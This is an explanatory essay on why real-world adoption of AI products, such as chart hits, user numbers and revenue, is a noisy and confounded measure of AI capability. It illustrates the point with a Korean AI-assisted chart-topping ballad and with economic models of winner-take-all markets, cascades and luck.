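# Why real-world adoption is a noisy and confounded signal of AI capability

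## What is inferred when market success is read as AI capability

People often judge what artificial intelligence (AI) can do by the market success of AI products, such as chart positions for songs, user numbers for chatbots, or revenue for the companies that sell them. In November 2026, a rock ballad with an AI-generated melody, arrangement and voice reached number one on Melon's Top 100, the most closely watched music chart in South Korea. *AI music tops local chart* (Pyo, 2026) reports that two professional composers had planned the song, written its lyrics and corrected the output of the AI music service Suno.

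The song may have charted because AI now composes as well as successful songwriters do, because two experienced songwriters made good use of a new tool, or because short videos brought an ordinary ballad to a large audience. The chart position is consistent with all three explanations, and a chatbot's user numbers or an AI company's sales are ambiguous in the same way.

### Basic terms

An AI system's *capability* is what it can reliably produce or do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it. Similarly, a cook at a lunch market has a capability if she can make good dumplings nine days out of ten with her own pan and usual flour. *Adoption* is how widely people use, buy, stream or download a system or its output. In the cook's case, it is the number of people who buy her dumplings. A *deployment-based indicator* is a measure of capability that an observer takes from real-world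 use or sales. A passer-by who has never eaten at her stall and judges her cooking by the length of the queue is relying on one.

In a *winner-take-all market*, a few products receive most of the sales or attention, as when two or three of the thirty lunch stalls take most of the day's money. *Distribution* covers everything that puts a product in front of people. For the cook it might be a spot beside the gate or a contract with a nearby office. For software it is often a default setting, and for a song a place on a popular playlist. *Social influence* is the effect of other people's visible choices on one's own, as when a visitor to a strange town picks the fuller of two restaurants.

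Noise and confounders both make adoption a less reliable signal of capability. *Noise* is unpredictable variation in success that is unrelated to quality, as when a coach party stops at a market and happens to choose the noodle stall. A *confounder* is something other than capability that systematically affects adoption, just as a stall beside the market gate consistently outsells one at the back, whoever is cooking.

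The indicators are supposed to measure capability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". To check such a claim, the paper argues, an evaluator has to choose a set of queries (occasions on which the ability could show itself) and a success condition. In the paper's example, testers want to know whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Each vase they hand him is a query, and he succeeds when his verdict agrees with what they already know. If they hand him only Yuan dynasty vases, his score is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only so far as the two kinds are alike.

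A music chart is a strange test of AI capability. Nobody chose the queries, nobody outside the studio knows how many drafts the composers threw away, and success is measured by rank among whatever other songs, new or old, people were playing at the time. But the chart does rather well on what Harding and Sharadin call "ecological validity", the resemblance between a test and the setting in which people will use the model, because the market is that setting.

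They also separate what a model can do from what a user can do with it. They note that a model might be unable to create malware, while inexperienced programmers could still create malware by using it. Similarly, the Korean ballad's chart position is direct evidence that two composers with a decade of experience can make a number-one song using Suno, but not that Suno can write one.

### From capability to success, and back again

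Between the machine and the chart stands a middle term, *quality*: the stable features of a product that make it do well on average across many runs of the same market. Nobody gets to rerun November 2026, so quality in this sense is not something an observer can look up. It is still the right notion, because it separates what a song contributes to its own success from what the circumstances contribute. The causal chain then has two links:

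capability of the system → quality of one output → success in the market

Reading market success as AI capability means reasoning backward from effect to cause. A listener might infer that a number-one song is good, and then that the AI system behind it can make good songs. Both steps can be wrong, so the conclusion is less certain than either one. Suppose the listener is 70 percent sure that a number-one song is good and, if it is good, 60 percent sure that the AI can reliably make such songs unaided. The listener can then be only 42 percent sure that both are true.

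Human selection and editing affect the link between a model's capability and the quality of its released output. If a music generator produces a usable song once in a hundred attempts, a producer who generates 300 drafts has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one usable song (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and the public hears only that one. Nobody can tell from the released song whether the generator succeeds once in a hundred attempts or every time. The definition of capability depends on reliability, which can't be judged from a single selected output.

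Editing then improves the selected draft. For a follow-up single by the same Korean duo, The Korea Daily's *AI musician Meomure* (2026) describes composers who moved promising segments from Suno into ordinary production software, reworked the chords and arrangement, and fed the result back into Suno. Outsiders often cannot tell which parts the AI made. Pyo credits Suno with the melody, arrangement and vocals of the chart-topping song, while an earlier article, The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026), mentions Suno only for the vocals.

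With software, people also use the model through a product, which may make the model look better or worse than it is. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the path from invention to widespread use into four stages: methods and capabilities (such as large language models), products (such as an AI code editor), early adoption (individuals building simple apps with AI), and adaptation, when people reorganise what they do around the technology. He sees a big gap between models and products. A capable model may therefore look weak in a clumsy editor, and a company can improve the editor without changing the model.

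More confounders affect the link from quality to success. Price is the most obvious, since a company that gives its chatbot away will have more users than one that charges for an equally good chatbot. A phone maker that preinstalls an assistant gains users who never compared it with anything else. People also copy choices they can see, so listeners play the songs at the top of a chart and keep them there. Fraud raises the count without adding anyone who likes the product, as when someone pays for automated accounts to stream a track or buys up copies of his own book. A song can also succeed by luck, because the right person used it in a video in the right week.

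All of these forces can also reduce adoption. A strong system with a high price and no sales channel may find few customers, and an observer who concludes from its poor sales that the system is weak makes the same mistake as one who infers strength from high sales.

Market success can also make an AI company's models more capable. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power makes better AI. Revenue and capability could rise together for years in such a loop, but part of the correlation would come from revenue funding better models, so it would not show how well sales reflect what the models could already do.

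### Why more data cures noise and leaves confounding alone

The forces at the link from quality to success are of two kinds, and the difference decides what an observer can do about them. A simple way to write it is

success = quality + confounders + noise

where each term stands for its contribution to, say, the day's sales. Back at the lunch market, suppose that the dumplings and the noodles are equally good, that the dumpling stall stands beside the gate, and that the gate is worth 30 extra portions a day. Chance events move the gap between the two stalls up or down by a typical 40 portions. On any one day the result is then close to useless: the noodle stall comes out ahead on more than one day in five, in spite of the gate.

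If the observer averages 100 days of records, and each day's luck is independent of the last, the typical chance error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of days, from 40 portions to 4. The 30 portions due to the gate remain, and would still remain after 10,000 days. The observer therefore sees a clear and stable lead for the dumplings and draws a false conclusion about the cooking. If anything, the extra data has made things worse, because the observer now has good reason to feel sure that the lead is real. More cases reduce noise, but removing a confounder requires a different comparison, one in which the stalls swap places or draw lots for the gate.

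It is easy to miscount the cases. Five hundred customers who each choose a stall independently provide five hundred pieces of evidence, but they provide far fewer if they join the longer queue because it is longer, since an accident in the first ten minutes can determine what the rest do. For the same reason, a million streams of one song may amount to little more than one random draw, so a large total doesn't guarantee that luck has averaged out. The sample also has to include failures, because luck doesn't average out among only the songs on the chart, which good luck helped put there.

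A confounder that affects a whole industry is even harder to remove. You and Bye ask how much of the growth in AI revenue comes from better models and how much from diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology to new users. They argue that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while. Because every AI company sells into the same young market, averaging across companies doesn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of new customers.

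### The indicators, and why people reach for them

People read four kinds of indicator as evidence of AI capability. One kind, chart and bestseller milestones, concerns a single output and depends on a formula that someone chose. Pyo (2026) reports in *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate* that the Korean ballad later took first place on a television music show with 4,997 points, of which 4,883 came from digital music and none from album sales, social media or live voting. Different weights could have given another song first place.

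User counts measure how many people or accounts use a product in a week or a month. Inferring AI capability from them means judging a product that generates millions of outputs rather than a single output, so the selection of a lucky draft matters less, while price and default settings matter more.

Revenue and market share also show that somebody paid. The research group Epoch AI collects such figures, and its *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) presents revenue and usage as a record of how AI is already affecting the world, which is a more careful claim than one about capability. Revenue is also hard to compare between companies because they count it differently. You and Bye point out that when customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only its own share of the sale, while Anthropic books the full price.

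The remaining measures of adoption are downloads and survey rates. A download may never lead to use, and a survey that asks firms whether they "use AI" counts daily use and a single trial the same way. Researchers can measure adoption and capability separately. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha et al., 2026) estimated adoption by matching public chat logs to a standard list of occupational tasks, and tested a model on tasks of that kind in a separate step.

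One reason to look at markets as well as test results is that a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, is informative only while models fall between failing everything and passing everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate too quickly to track long-run trends. Revenue has no maximum score. Another reason is doubt about whether test scores mean much outside the test. Narayanan holds that evaluations of models do not show whether products are useful, and *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for whom "the real benchmark for AI progress" is the difference it makes in people's lives. Buyers have money at stake and live with their purchases, so they may notice faults or merits that a judge in a short blind comparison would miss.

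Forecasters have built the inference into their models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. One of its three methods fits an exponential curve from a capability score, which combines many benchmarks, to the leading developer's revenue. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on that score. The forecasters extend the curve and guess how much revenue a company would have on reaching the milestone. This is the two-link chain with the middle term left out. They fit the curve from capability to revenue, then use it to infer capability from revenue. The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast, acknowledges that the method omits other drivers of revenue, such as profit margins and the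 share of computing power that a company sets aside for serving customers. The forecasters tried to allow for these by judgement, and they put most weight on a different method, which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers.

The inference from profit to capability has also appeared in a contract. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended for years on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is hard to apply legally. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a December 2024 report in The Information that the two companies had agreed on a more measurable test: OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion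 in profits for its earliest investors. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this test was added to the requirement to outperform humans. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. By April 2026 the companies had agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the clause was dead.

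## Models of winner-take-all markets

Economists and mathematicians have built several models of winner-take-all markets. All of them produce lopsided markets, but in some the best product always wins, while in others the winner may be no better than dozens of forgotten rivals. Anyone who infers a product's quality from its success is relying on one of these models, usually without saying which.

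### Stars by talent and stars by chance

Sherwin Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) explains stardom by differences in talent combined with cheap copying. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) illustrates the argument with singers. A singer could once serve only a limited audience, so singers of every level found listeners. Recordings let everyone hear the best singer cheaply.

A small difference in talent can become a large difference in income. Suppose that listeners value the best singer's album at ten cents more than the runner-up's, and that copies cost nothing to make. Even if the runner-up gives her album away, the best singer can charge just under ten cents and keep every listener. She earns about $100 in a town of a thousand people and about $10 million in a market of 100 million, while the runner-up sells nothing in either place. In this model the best singer always wins,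 but the size of her lead depends on the size of the market and hardly at all on how much better she is.

The economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot objected that talent and copying do not fully explain what stars earn. If the star in the example asked for 50 cents, her listeners would leave for the free album, so something else must keep fans loyal to expensive stars. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) argued that models like Rosen's cannot explain why experts routinely fail to pick hits, because the models assume that everyone knows the quality of each product and that quality determines success.

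Glenn MacDonald's 1988 model of rising stars drops the assumption that everyone knows who is talented. It defines talent as the probability of giving a good performance, so talent, like AI capability, is a matter of reliability. Audiences see only a performer's track record, not this probability, and performers with poor records drop out. In this model, fame is good evidence of talent because it rests on many performances rather than one.

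Adler's own theory, first published in 1985, does not depend on differences in talent. People enjoy an artist more the more they know about her, and they learn by listening, talking with friends and reading the press. Conversation partners and press coverage are easier to find for a popular artist, so each listener benefits from choosing the artist others have chosen. At first, listeners pick at random among equally talented artists. When one artist happens to get slightly ahead, other listeners switch to her and her lead grows. An equally talented rival cannot win them back even by charging less, because they would find fewer people to talk to about her.

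Artists can try to gain the initial lead rather than rely on luck, and Adler mentions musicians who pay disc jockeys for airplay. He also warns against using a quick comparison to judge which of two artists is better. A listener already knows the star's work and has learned how to enjoy it, so an unknown rival will sound worse even if she is just as good.

Attempts to test the two theories on sales data have been inconclusive. William Hamlen measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and found that record sales rose with it, but that voices differed far more than sales did, which is the reverse of Rosen's prediction. Günther Schulze replied that harmonic quality may be the wrong measure for rock or folk singers. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox showed that success among artists follows the distribution that a snowballing process would produce. Schulze answered that choices based on talent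 could produce the same distribution, so skewed sales fit both theories.

### The Pólya urn

The snowball in Adler's theory is a case of *cumulative advantage*, in which early success causes later success regardless of the product's quality. Its simplest mathematical model is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

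In a music market, downloads take the place of the balls. Two identical songs start with one download each, and each new listener downloads one of them with probability proportional to its count so far. The first listener picks either song with probability 1/2, making the counts 2–1 or 1–2. The second picks the leader with probability 2/3, so after two listeners the counts are 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3, each with probability 1/3 (for 3–1, 1/2 × 2/3). After three listeners, each of the four possible results has probability 1/4. The pattern continues, so after any number of listeners every possible split is equally likely.

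In the long run, the first song's share of downloads is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. It ends above 75 percent a quarter of the time and below 25 percent another quarter of the time, so half the time one of two identical songs holds more than three quarters of the downloads. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) proves more generally that, for any number of competitors, the shares settle when feedback is roughly proportional to the count, but at values that differ from one run to the next.

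Because the shares settle, the result looks like a judgment of the songs' quality. Once a song has 7,000 of 10,000 downloads, the next download changes its share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The lead will continue to look stable, and more data from the same market will not reveal that the songs are equally good.

An early advantage also has lasting effects. If one of the identical songs starts with two downloads and the other with one, the expected final share of the favoured song rises from 1/2 to 2/3. It has a 75 percent chance of finishing ahead and a 44 percent chance of taking more than three quarters of the market, while its rival has a 6 percent chance of taking that much. Luck matters less when the starting counts are larger. If both songs begin with ten downloads instead of one, the chance that either ends with more than 75 percent of the market falls from 50 percent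 to under 2 percent.

### When the better song wins

The urn model can represent quality by giving each song a weight. Suppose song A is 10 percent better than song B, meaning that listeners would pick it 1.1 times as often if the two had equal downloads. Under proportional feedback, the odds that the next listener picks A over B are then 1.1 times the ratio of A's downloads to B's.

*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) shows that when competitors differ in ability, the abler one's share eventually approaches 100 percent. For example, if A is 1.1 times as able as B but trails with 500 downloads to B's 1,000, A holds 33 percent of the market but attracts 35 percent of new listeners (1.1 out of 3.1), so its share gradually rises.

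But the better song, A, catches up very slowly. Each time B's count doubles, A's count grows by a factor of about 2.14, so A gains about 7 percent on B. A needs ten such doublings to close a two-to-one gap, by which time each song has about a million downloads. If A had trailed by ten to one, B's count would have to grow ten-billionfold before A caught up. For a song with 1,000 downloads, that is more than a thousand downloads for every person on earth. Bad starts are also common. When both songs begin with one download, the worse one still leads about one time in three after 1,000 downloads, and a little more than one time in five after a million.

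A song twice as good as its rival recovers far sooner than one that is only slightly better, making up a tenfold deficit by the time the rival's count has grown tenfold. Under proportional feedback, success therefore separates very good products from mediocre ones fairly quickly, but it may not separate good ones from slightly better ones before a chart run ends.

Feedback can also be weaker or stronger than proportional. Listeners might respond to the square root of the download count, so a song with four times the downloads attracts only twice the listeners. They might instead respond to the square of the count, so a song with twice the downloads attracts four times the listeners. The table gives the long-run result for each case, with A again 10 percent better than B.

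| Pull of a song's count | Two equal songs | A is 10 percent better |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the count (weaker than proportional) | Even split | Settles at about 55 to 45 in A's favour |
| The count itself (proportional) | Any split, all equally likely | A's share approaches 100 percent, perhaps after a very long time |
| Square of the count (stronger than proportional) | One song takes nearly everything, and it may be either | Either song may take nearly everything |

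In the bottom row, the better song, A, can lose permanently. With 500 downloads to B's 1,000, A attracts 22 percent of new listeners, less than its current share of 33 percent, so it falls further behind. It gains ground only while its share is above about 48 percent. Quality therefore decides the outcome when the songs are nearly tied, but has almost no effect once luck has given one of them a large lead.

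Quality wins in the long run when popularity feedback is no stronger than proportional. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) finds the same threshold for shops where customers try a product before deciding to buy. When the shop lists its products by quality and the pull of popularity is proportional, the best product ends up with a monopoly. If the pull is weaker, all products survive with shares that reflect their quality. If it is stronger, one product probably takes over, and it may not be the best. In simulations, listing products by quality served the market better than listing them by popularity.

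Sales figures alone don't show how strong the feedback is. When Salganik and colleagues ran the same music market several times, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. This suggests that quality influenced success without determining it.

### Information cascades

In the urn model, listeners copy one another by a mechanical rule. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that fully rational people can also make the wrong choice by copying one another.

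Suppose a software tool has an even chance of being worth its price, and firms decide one after another whether to buy it. Each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. Each firm sees earlier firms' decisions but not their trial results.

The first firm follows its own trial. The second can infer the first trial's result from the first firm's decision. If its own trial agrees, it makes the same decision. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. If both firms buy, the third knows that the first trial was favourable and that the second probably was. Together these outweigh a single unfavourable trial, so the third firm buys whatever its own trial found. Later firms therefore learn nothing about its trial from its purchase. The fourth firm and every firm after it are in the same position, so they buy too. This is an *information cascade*.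 Two initial refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two firms decide differently, the evidence cancels out and the third firm follows its own trial, as the first did.

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the first two decisions. Say the tool is in fact worth buying. Both firms buy with probability 0.36 (two correct trials) plus 0.12 (one correct trial and one wrong one, with a coin toss that ends in two purchases), or 0.48. Both refuse with probability 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. In the remaining 24 percent of cases they differ and the process restarts with the same odds. So the share of cascades that settle on the wrong choice is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37 percent. For trials that are right with probability p, the general formula is

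(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

A firm that relied only on its own trial would be wrong 40 percent of the time, so watching earlier buyers, however many, cuts the error by only three points. If firms published their trial results, late buyers could combine the evidence and would almost certainly choose correctly. Even when trials are right 80 percent of the time, 14 percent of cascades are wrong. When trials are right 60 percent of the time, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten firms is below one in a thousand. Adoption by ten thousand customers may therefore reflect the evidence of only two or three trials.

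*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of research, including Abhijit Banerjee's 1992 model of people choosing from a continuous range of options, only one of which brings a reward. Some people have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, but they don't know which. Since a near miss brings no reward, copying an earlier person's exact choice is better than picking something close to it, and a group can settle on a worthless tip.

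The same review explains why small differences among early buyers matter so much. If the first firm's trials are known to be slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second firm and every later firm copy its choice, so the whole market's choice depends only on the first firm's trials.

A cascade is also easy to break, because everyone in it knows that it rests on little evidence. One informative public review can be enough to make firms trust their own trials again, so a product that owes its popularity to a cascade should be vulnerable to good news about a rival. Cascades also depend on coarse choices. A decision to buy or not reveals little of what a customer has learned. When choices vary continuously with customers' opinions, later customers can infer those opinions and keep learning. How much people use a product could therefore reveal more about what they think of it than how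 many have bought it.

### Network effects and lock-in

In a cascade, other people's choices are only evidence about a product. With *network effects*, which Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed in 1985, those choices also make the product more useful. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A railway gains more from a track width when more of its neighbours use it, so the width that most railways have chosen is the best choice for the next railway, even if engineers would prefer another.

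*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), models how such feedback affects competition between two technologies, A and B. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology becomes more beneficial as more people adopt it. An outside observer knows every buyer's preferences but not the order in which buyers arrive.

In a made-up example, buyers of one type get a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, buyers of the other type get 8 from A and 9 from B, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its benefit for both types. At first buyers follow their own tastes, and A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each purchase. If A ever leads by more than 10 adopters, buyers who would otherwise prefer B start choosing A. If B ever leads by more than 20, buyers who would otherwise prefer A start choosing B. From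 then on every new buyer chooses the leader, which Arthur calls lock-in.

Technology A is better on average, with a basic benefit of 9 against 8.5 for B. A wins about two times in three, and B wins the rest. Lock-in happens after a little over 200 buyers on average, even if millions more follow. An observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market and can calculate the odds for each, but cannot predict which will win. After lock-in, a small subsidy for the losing technology has no effect, because the gap widens with every purchase.

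If each adoption made a technology less attractive, for instance by using up the best dam sites for hydroelectric power, buyers would drift back to whichever technology had fallen behind. The market would end up evenly split regardless of who came first. Arthur concluded that in such markets historians may attribute a winner's success to its superiority, but not in markets where each adoption makes a technology more attractive. The QWERTY keyboard is a much-disputed example of the second kind. Even in markets of that kind, two technologies can coexist if the gains from adoption run out after a while.

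His argument implies that testing products after the fact cannot show which one started ahead. Many technologies improve with use, as engineers learn from experience and fix faults. The winner may then be the best product by the time anyone compares them, even though its rival would have become better still with the same number of users. The loop that You and Bye describe, in which revenue pays for computing power and computing power leads to better AI models, works in a similar way.

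Economists were slow to accept the idea. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected his paper over six years. The Economic Journal published it in 1989, and the theory became standard for technology markets over the next decade.

### Quality, imitation and platform feedback together

Real audiences imitate friends, see what a platform shows them and form opinions of their own, all at once. Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, put the three forces into one model of users and competing channels, such as those on YouTube. At each step, the probability that a user engages with a channel is

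α × (engagement among the people who influence the user) + β × (the channel's share of all engagement) + γ × (the channel's quality).

The three weights add up to one. The middle term stands for a platform that shows people what is already popular.

If γ is zero, so that quality has no influence, one channel eventually captures every user. Any channel that starts with at least one supporter can win. Its chances depend on how many supporters it starts with and how influential they are, and the platform's feedback can reinforce or reverse an initial advantage.

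If γ, the weight users give to quality, is above zero, no channel keeps the whole audience forever, and each channel's average popularity over a long enough period does not depend on how it started. When γ is small, however, popularity stays concentrated on one channel for long stretches before it passes to another, so a single observation shows only which channel is dominant at the time. The chance that the dominant channel loses its position at any step is roughly proportional to γ, so if users give quality a tenth as much weight, a channel typically stays dominant for about ten times as long.

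The researchers simulated 500 users and five channels whose quality ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 and was visible to every user, and they repeated each simulation 60 times. With γ at 0.8, popularity followed the order of quality. With γ at 0.1 and the remaining weight split evenly between friends and platform, channels of different quality could be similarly popular, and in some runs a weaker channel became very popular. With γ at 0.01 and the platform's weight at 0.9, popularity varied even more.

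A platform can also break up a monopoly by reserving some exposure for every channel, even if users ignore quality completely. Frequent changes at the top of a chart may therefore come from users who judge quality well or from a platform that shuffles its recommendations.

Ravazzi and colleagues compared the model with weekly views of 21 French news channels on YouTube between June 2020 and July 2023. The channels' shares of views fluctuated from week to week, while their running averages stabilized in most cases, as the model predicts. Two channels, Le Parisien and Le HuffPost, trended steadily up or down instead. The stable averages are weak support for the model, because a loyal audience or a large budget could also produce them. Ravazzi and colleagues had no separate measure of each channel's quality, so they could not estimate how much weight viewers give to quality.

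## How much one success can reveal about quality

Inferring a product's quality from one hit requires knowing how much of success comes from quality, which Ravazzi and colleagues could not estimate for their news channels. *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to one number, the share of the variation in success that would remain even if everyone could see quality perfectly.

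### Luck's share of success

Their model is

success = f(quality) + luck

where f(quality) is the average success of products of a given quality, and luck is whatever pushes a particular product above or below that average. Luck's share of the variation is

F = E[Var(S|Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

Var(S) is the variance of success, a measure of how much success varies across all products. Var(S|Q) is the variance among products of equal quality, and E averages that variance over the quality levels. R² is the share of the variance in success that quality accounts for.

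Suppose two ordinary songs get 2,000 and 6,000 streams, and two good songs get 6,000 and 10,000. Counting in thousands, the variance is 8 across all four songs and 4 within each pair. F, the share of the variance that remains among songs of equal quality, is therefore 4/8. Half of the variation is luck, and a song with 6,000 streams could be either ordinary or good.

Martin and colleagues call a market with F near zero a "skill world" and one with F near one a "luck world". Following the writer Michael Mauboussin, they put tennis near the skill end, roulette at the luck end, and most business in between.

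F depends on which products are compared as well as on the market. If publishers reject every bad manuscript, the books in the shops differ little in quality, and luck explains most of the differences in sales. If the rejected manuscripts were on sale too, quality would explain much more. An estimate of F for professionally published books therefore doesn't apply to a website where anyone can upload anything.

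### What forecasters have managed to explain

Nobody can observe quality directly, so researchers estimate R² by trying to predict success from everything known before release. The variation they cannot predict comes from luck or from factors they failed to measure.

In *Everyone's an Influencer*, Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011) followed 74 million links that 1.6 million Twitter users posted in the autumn of 2009, and counted how many people reposted each one. They trained a model on the first month and used it to predict how far each user's links would spread, on average, in the second. The only useful predictors were a user's number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before. The model predicted the averages of large groups of users almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), but it was often wrong about individuals (R² = 0.34).

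They also paid workers to rate several hundred of the linked pages. Pages that the workers found interesting spread further on average, but adding the ratings did not improve predictions for single posts, where R² was 0.31.

Martin and colleagues had far more data, 852 million tweets from February 2015 linking to 100 popular English-language websites. They trained their models on three weeks of tweets and tested them on the fourth. Facts about the content, including how well the same link had done before, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting gave nearly 0.2, and adding that person's past success raised it to 0.42. The best result, on the subset of tweets with complete information, was 0.48, so more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

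Most of the explained variation came from who posted the link. A poster's past success reflects skill at choosing good links, but also audience size, which is part of distribution rather than quality. The 0.42 figure may therefore overestimate quality's share. But it could also be too low, because the researchers had only crude measures of how good the linked pages were.

To find out whether better data would help, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users in which posts spread like an infection. Their imaginary forecaster knew who had started each post and exactly how infectious it was. When all posts were equally infectious, R² was about 0.93, all from knowing who had posted. When infectiousness varied by 15 percent around its average, R² fell to 0.60, probably because the more infectious posts had larger and less predictable results. Errors in the forecaster's knowledge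 reduced R² further. The simulation leaves out much of how people share things, but it suggests that luck would still matter a good deal even with perfect information.

Some studies report much better predictions because they observe a product's early success first, a practice that Martin and colleagues call "peeking". An example is forecasting a film's total takings after its opening weekend. Such a forecast can help a cinema owner, but it isn't evidence of the film's quality. In the urn model, the shares after 10,000 downloads predict the final shares almost exactly, even though the songs are identical.

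The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes work by Shulman and colleagues and concludes that forecasts of cultural popularity depend mainly on early momentum and much less on the quality of the content. But in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026), which used posts from Bluesky and Reddit, even some models given data on a post's early spread had an R² near or below zero, meaning they did about as well as guessing the average every time, or worse.

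### Newer estimates

The Twitter studies are old, and they measured how links spread on one platform. Recent work covers other fields but measures slightly different things.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, studied people who publish software packages on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They measured a package's success by how many other packages came to depend on it, then compared packages by the same person. If a lasting personal trait explains success, a person's packages should have similar success however far apart they are in the career, but if one success merely lifts the next, that similarity should fade as the packages get farther apart.

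The lasting trait accounted for only about a fifth of the persistence in people's success, and the rest behaved like momentum. Ibrahim and Zaki don't call the trait ability, because it also includes a person's visibility and position on the platform. They detected no change in the trait's weight after the release of ChatGPT, but the estimated shift of +0.03 had an uncertainty range of −0.22 to +0.23, so a moderate change in either direction is possible.

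Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025) analysed 566,121 Goodreads book ratings in *Are some books better than others?* Differences between books explained 3.5 percent of the variation in ratings, while differences between readers explained 30 percent, since some people rate nearly everything highly. Among experienced reviewers, the share explained by books rose to 7.7 percent.

These figures describe single ratings, and averages are much more informative. If 100 readers rated each book independently, differences between books would explain about 79 percent of the variation in the average scores. Sales also add up the choices of many people, but luck averages out much less when buyers copy one another, like the customers in the lunch queue.

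Luck also matters more in some fields than in others. *Is it getting harder to make a hit?* (2024), a study of the US music charts, cites earlier research by Janosov and colleagues in which luck mattered more for careers in electronic music than in classical music.

None of these studies gives a clean R² for the link between the quality of a song, book or app and its sales. The example below therefore uses both 0.4, close to what the best Twitter forecasts achieved, and 0.1, nearer to what content alone could predict.

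### A worked example

Sales are so lopsided that it helps to use their logarithms, which makes a rise from 100 to 1,000 copies count as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Assume that quality and the logarithm of success both follow a bell curve, with each measured in standard deviations from its average. A standard deviation is the typical distance from the average. The correlation between the two, r, is the square root of R².

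About one product in 740 achieves success 3 standard deviations above average. The expected quality of such a product is r × 3 standard deviations above average. If R² is 0.4, r is 0.63 and the expected quality is 1.9 standard deviations above average, so the product is very likely good, but less exceptional than its sales. If R² is 0.1, r is 0.32 and the expected quality is only 0.95 standard deviations above average.

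The true quality could be higher or lower than this estimate, with a standard deviation of √(1 − R²), which is 0.77 when R² is 0.4. An average product would then be 1.9/0.77, or about 2.4, standard deviations below the estimate, so the chance that the hit is better than average is about 99 percent. When R² is 0.1, the chance is 84 percent. The table also includes a market where quality matters much more.

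| For a product 3 standard deviations above average in success | R² = 0.8 | R² = 0.4 | R² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality, in standard deviations above average | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Chance that it is better than average | almost 100% | 99% | 84% |
| Chance that its quality is in the top 1 percent | 79% | 29% | 7% |

A hit is good evidence that a product is better than average, but much weaker evidence that it is among the best. People who cite a chart-topping AI song to show that AI now writes as well as the best songwriters are relying on the weaker evidence.

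Most comparisons involve two products that are both less extreme. For two products picked at random, the chance that the more successful one is also the better one is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. If r is zero, the formula gives 1/2, a coin toss, and if r is one, it gives certainty. It gives about 72 percent when R² is 0.4 and about 60 percent when R² is 0.1. A large gap in success is more informative. The product 3 standard deviations above average is better than one with exactly average success 96 percent of the time if R² is 0.4, and 76 percent of the time if R² is 0.1.

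The same market can look predictable or unpredictable depending on the measure. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) reanalysed the 2015 Twitter data with a single model. The model left 60 percent of the variation unexplained, as measured by R² on all the data, but a researcher could call its predictions extremely accurate by testing how well it told successes from failures in part of the data.

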